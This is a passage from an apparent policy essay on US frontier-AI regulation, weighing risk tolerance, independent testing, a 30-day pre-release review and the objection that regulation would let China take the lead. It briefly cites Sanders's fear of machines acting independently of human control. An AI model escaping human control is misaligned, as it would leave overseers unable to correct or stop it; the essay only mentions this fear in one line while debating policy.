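Arguments about procedure can also hide a disagreement about how much danger to accept. Two legislators might agree on independent testers, random checks and generous staffing, but one might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe each year while the other would accept almost none. A better test could measure the risk, but they would still have to vote on the limit. If they leave the limit out of the law to preserve their agreement, the developer or the tester will set it, as already happens under California's SB 53.

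But part of the present dispute is about facts. Sanders fears machines that act independently of human control. Trump told an audience in September that robots would not take over the world and called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He was saying that the chance of catastrophe was negligible, not that he accepted a high chance in exchange for economic growth. Evidence from outside evaluators could in principle change his view or Sanders's.

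If Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project are right that nobody can yet reliably measure a future model's danger, tests cannot settle the factual dispute soon. Legislators will then have to decide for themselves how cautious to be while the experts still disagree, though good institutions can make that decision explicit.

### Rivals abroad

The most serious objection is that regulation could help China take the lead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." A country that loses its lead may lose influence over how others use the technology, so even someone who cares mainly about safety has reason to take this seriously.

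The force of the objection depends on the length and kind of delay. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". A 30-day review before release would use up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead. It would do so only once, because delaying every model by a month leaves the time between American releases unchanged. Developers could also keep using the model in their own research during the review, unless a rule such as Amodei's proposed waiting period prevented it. A review queue that grew with every release would be far more damaging, and the remedy for that is more testers.

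But if the new department needed two years to start work, about as long as the FRONTIER Act's first assessments might take, the pause would last two and a half to four times as long as the lead. On these figures, Johnson's objection holds against a pause that long unless China also stops. Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require an agreement with China, and compares such an agreement to Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev.

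China also regulates AI, and Kahn points out that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accepts that China is closing the gap, but denies in *An open letter to David Sacks* that American regulation is the cause. The United States had almost no federal regulation of frontier models while the gap was closing, which supports his view. Future regulation could still do harm, but this suggests that the American lead depends more on other things, such as chips, research and the protection of trade secrets. Rules that make companies guard their models' weights could even preserve that lead, since a rival could catch up by stealing a finished model.

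Going without a regulator also harms the country in the lead. The June suspension of Fable 5 came without warning to users and lasted more than half as long as a 30-day review. Kahn cites a *Financial Times* report that the British government has since begun studying how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security. Foreign customers who cannot predict the next suspension have a reason to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

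An agreement with China would be the most complete answer to the objection, but the prospects are poor. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A few days later, Trump said he had not wanted to do anything because the United States was ahead (Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Any treaty that limited development would also need inspectors whom both countries trusted with their most valuable commercial and military secrets. American companies have only just begun to admit evaluators from their own country, and on terms the companies largely control.
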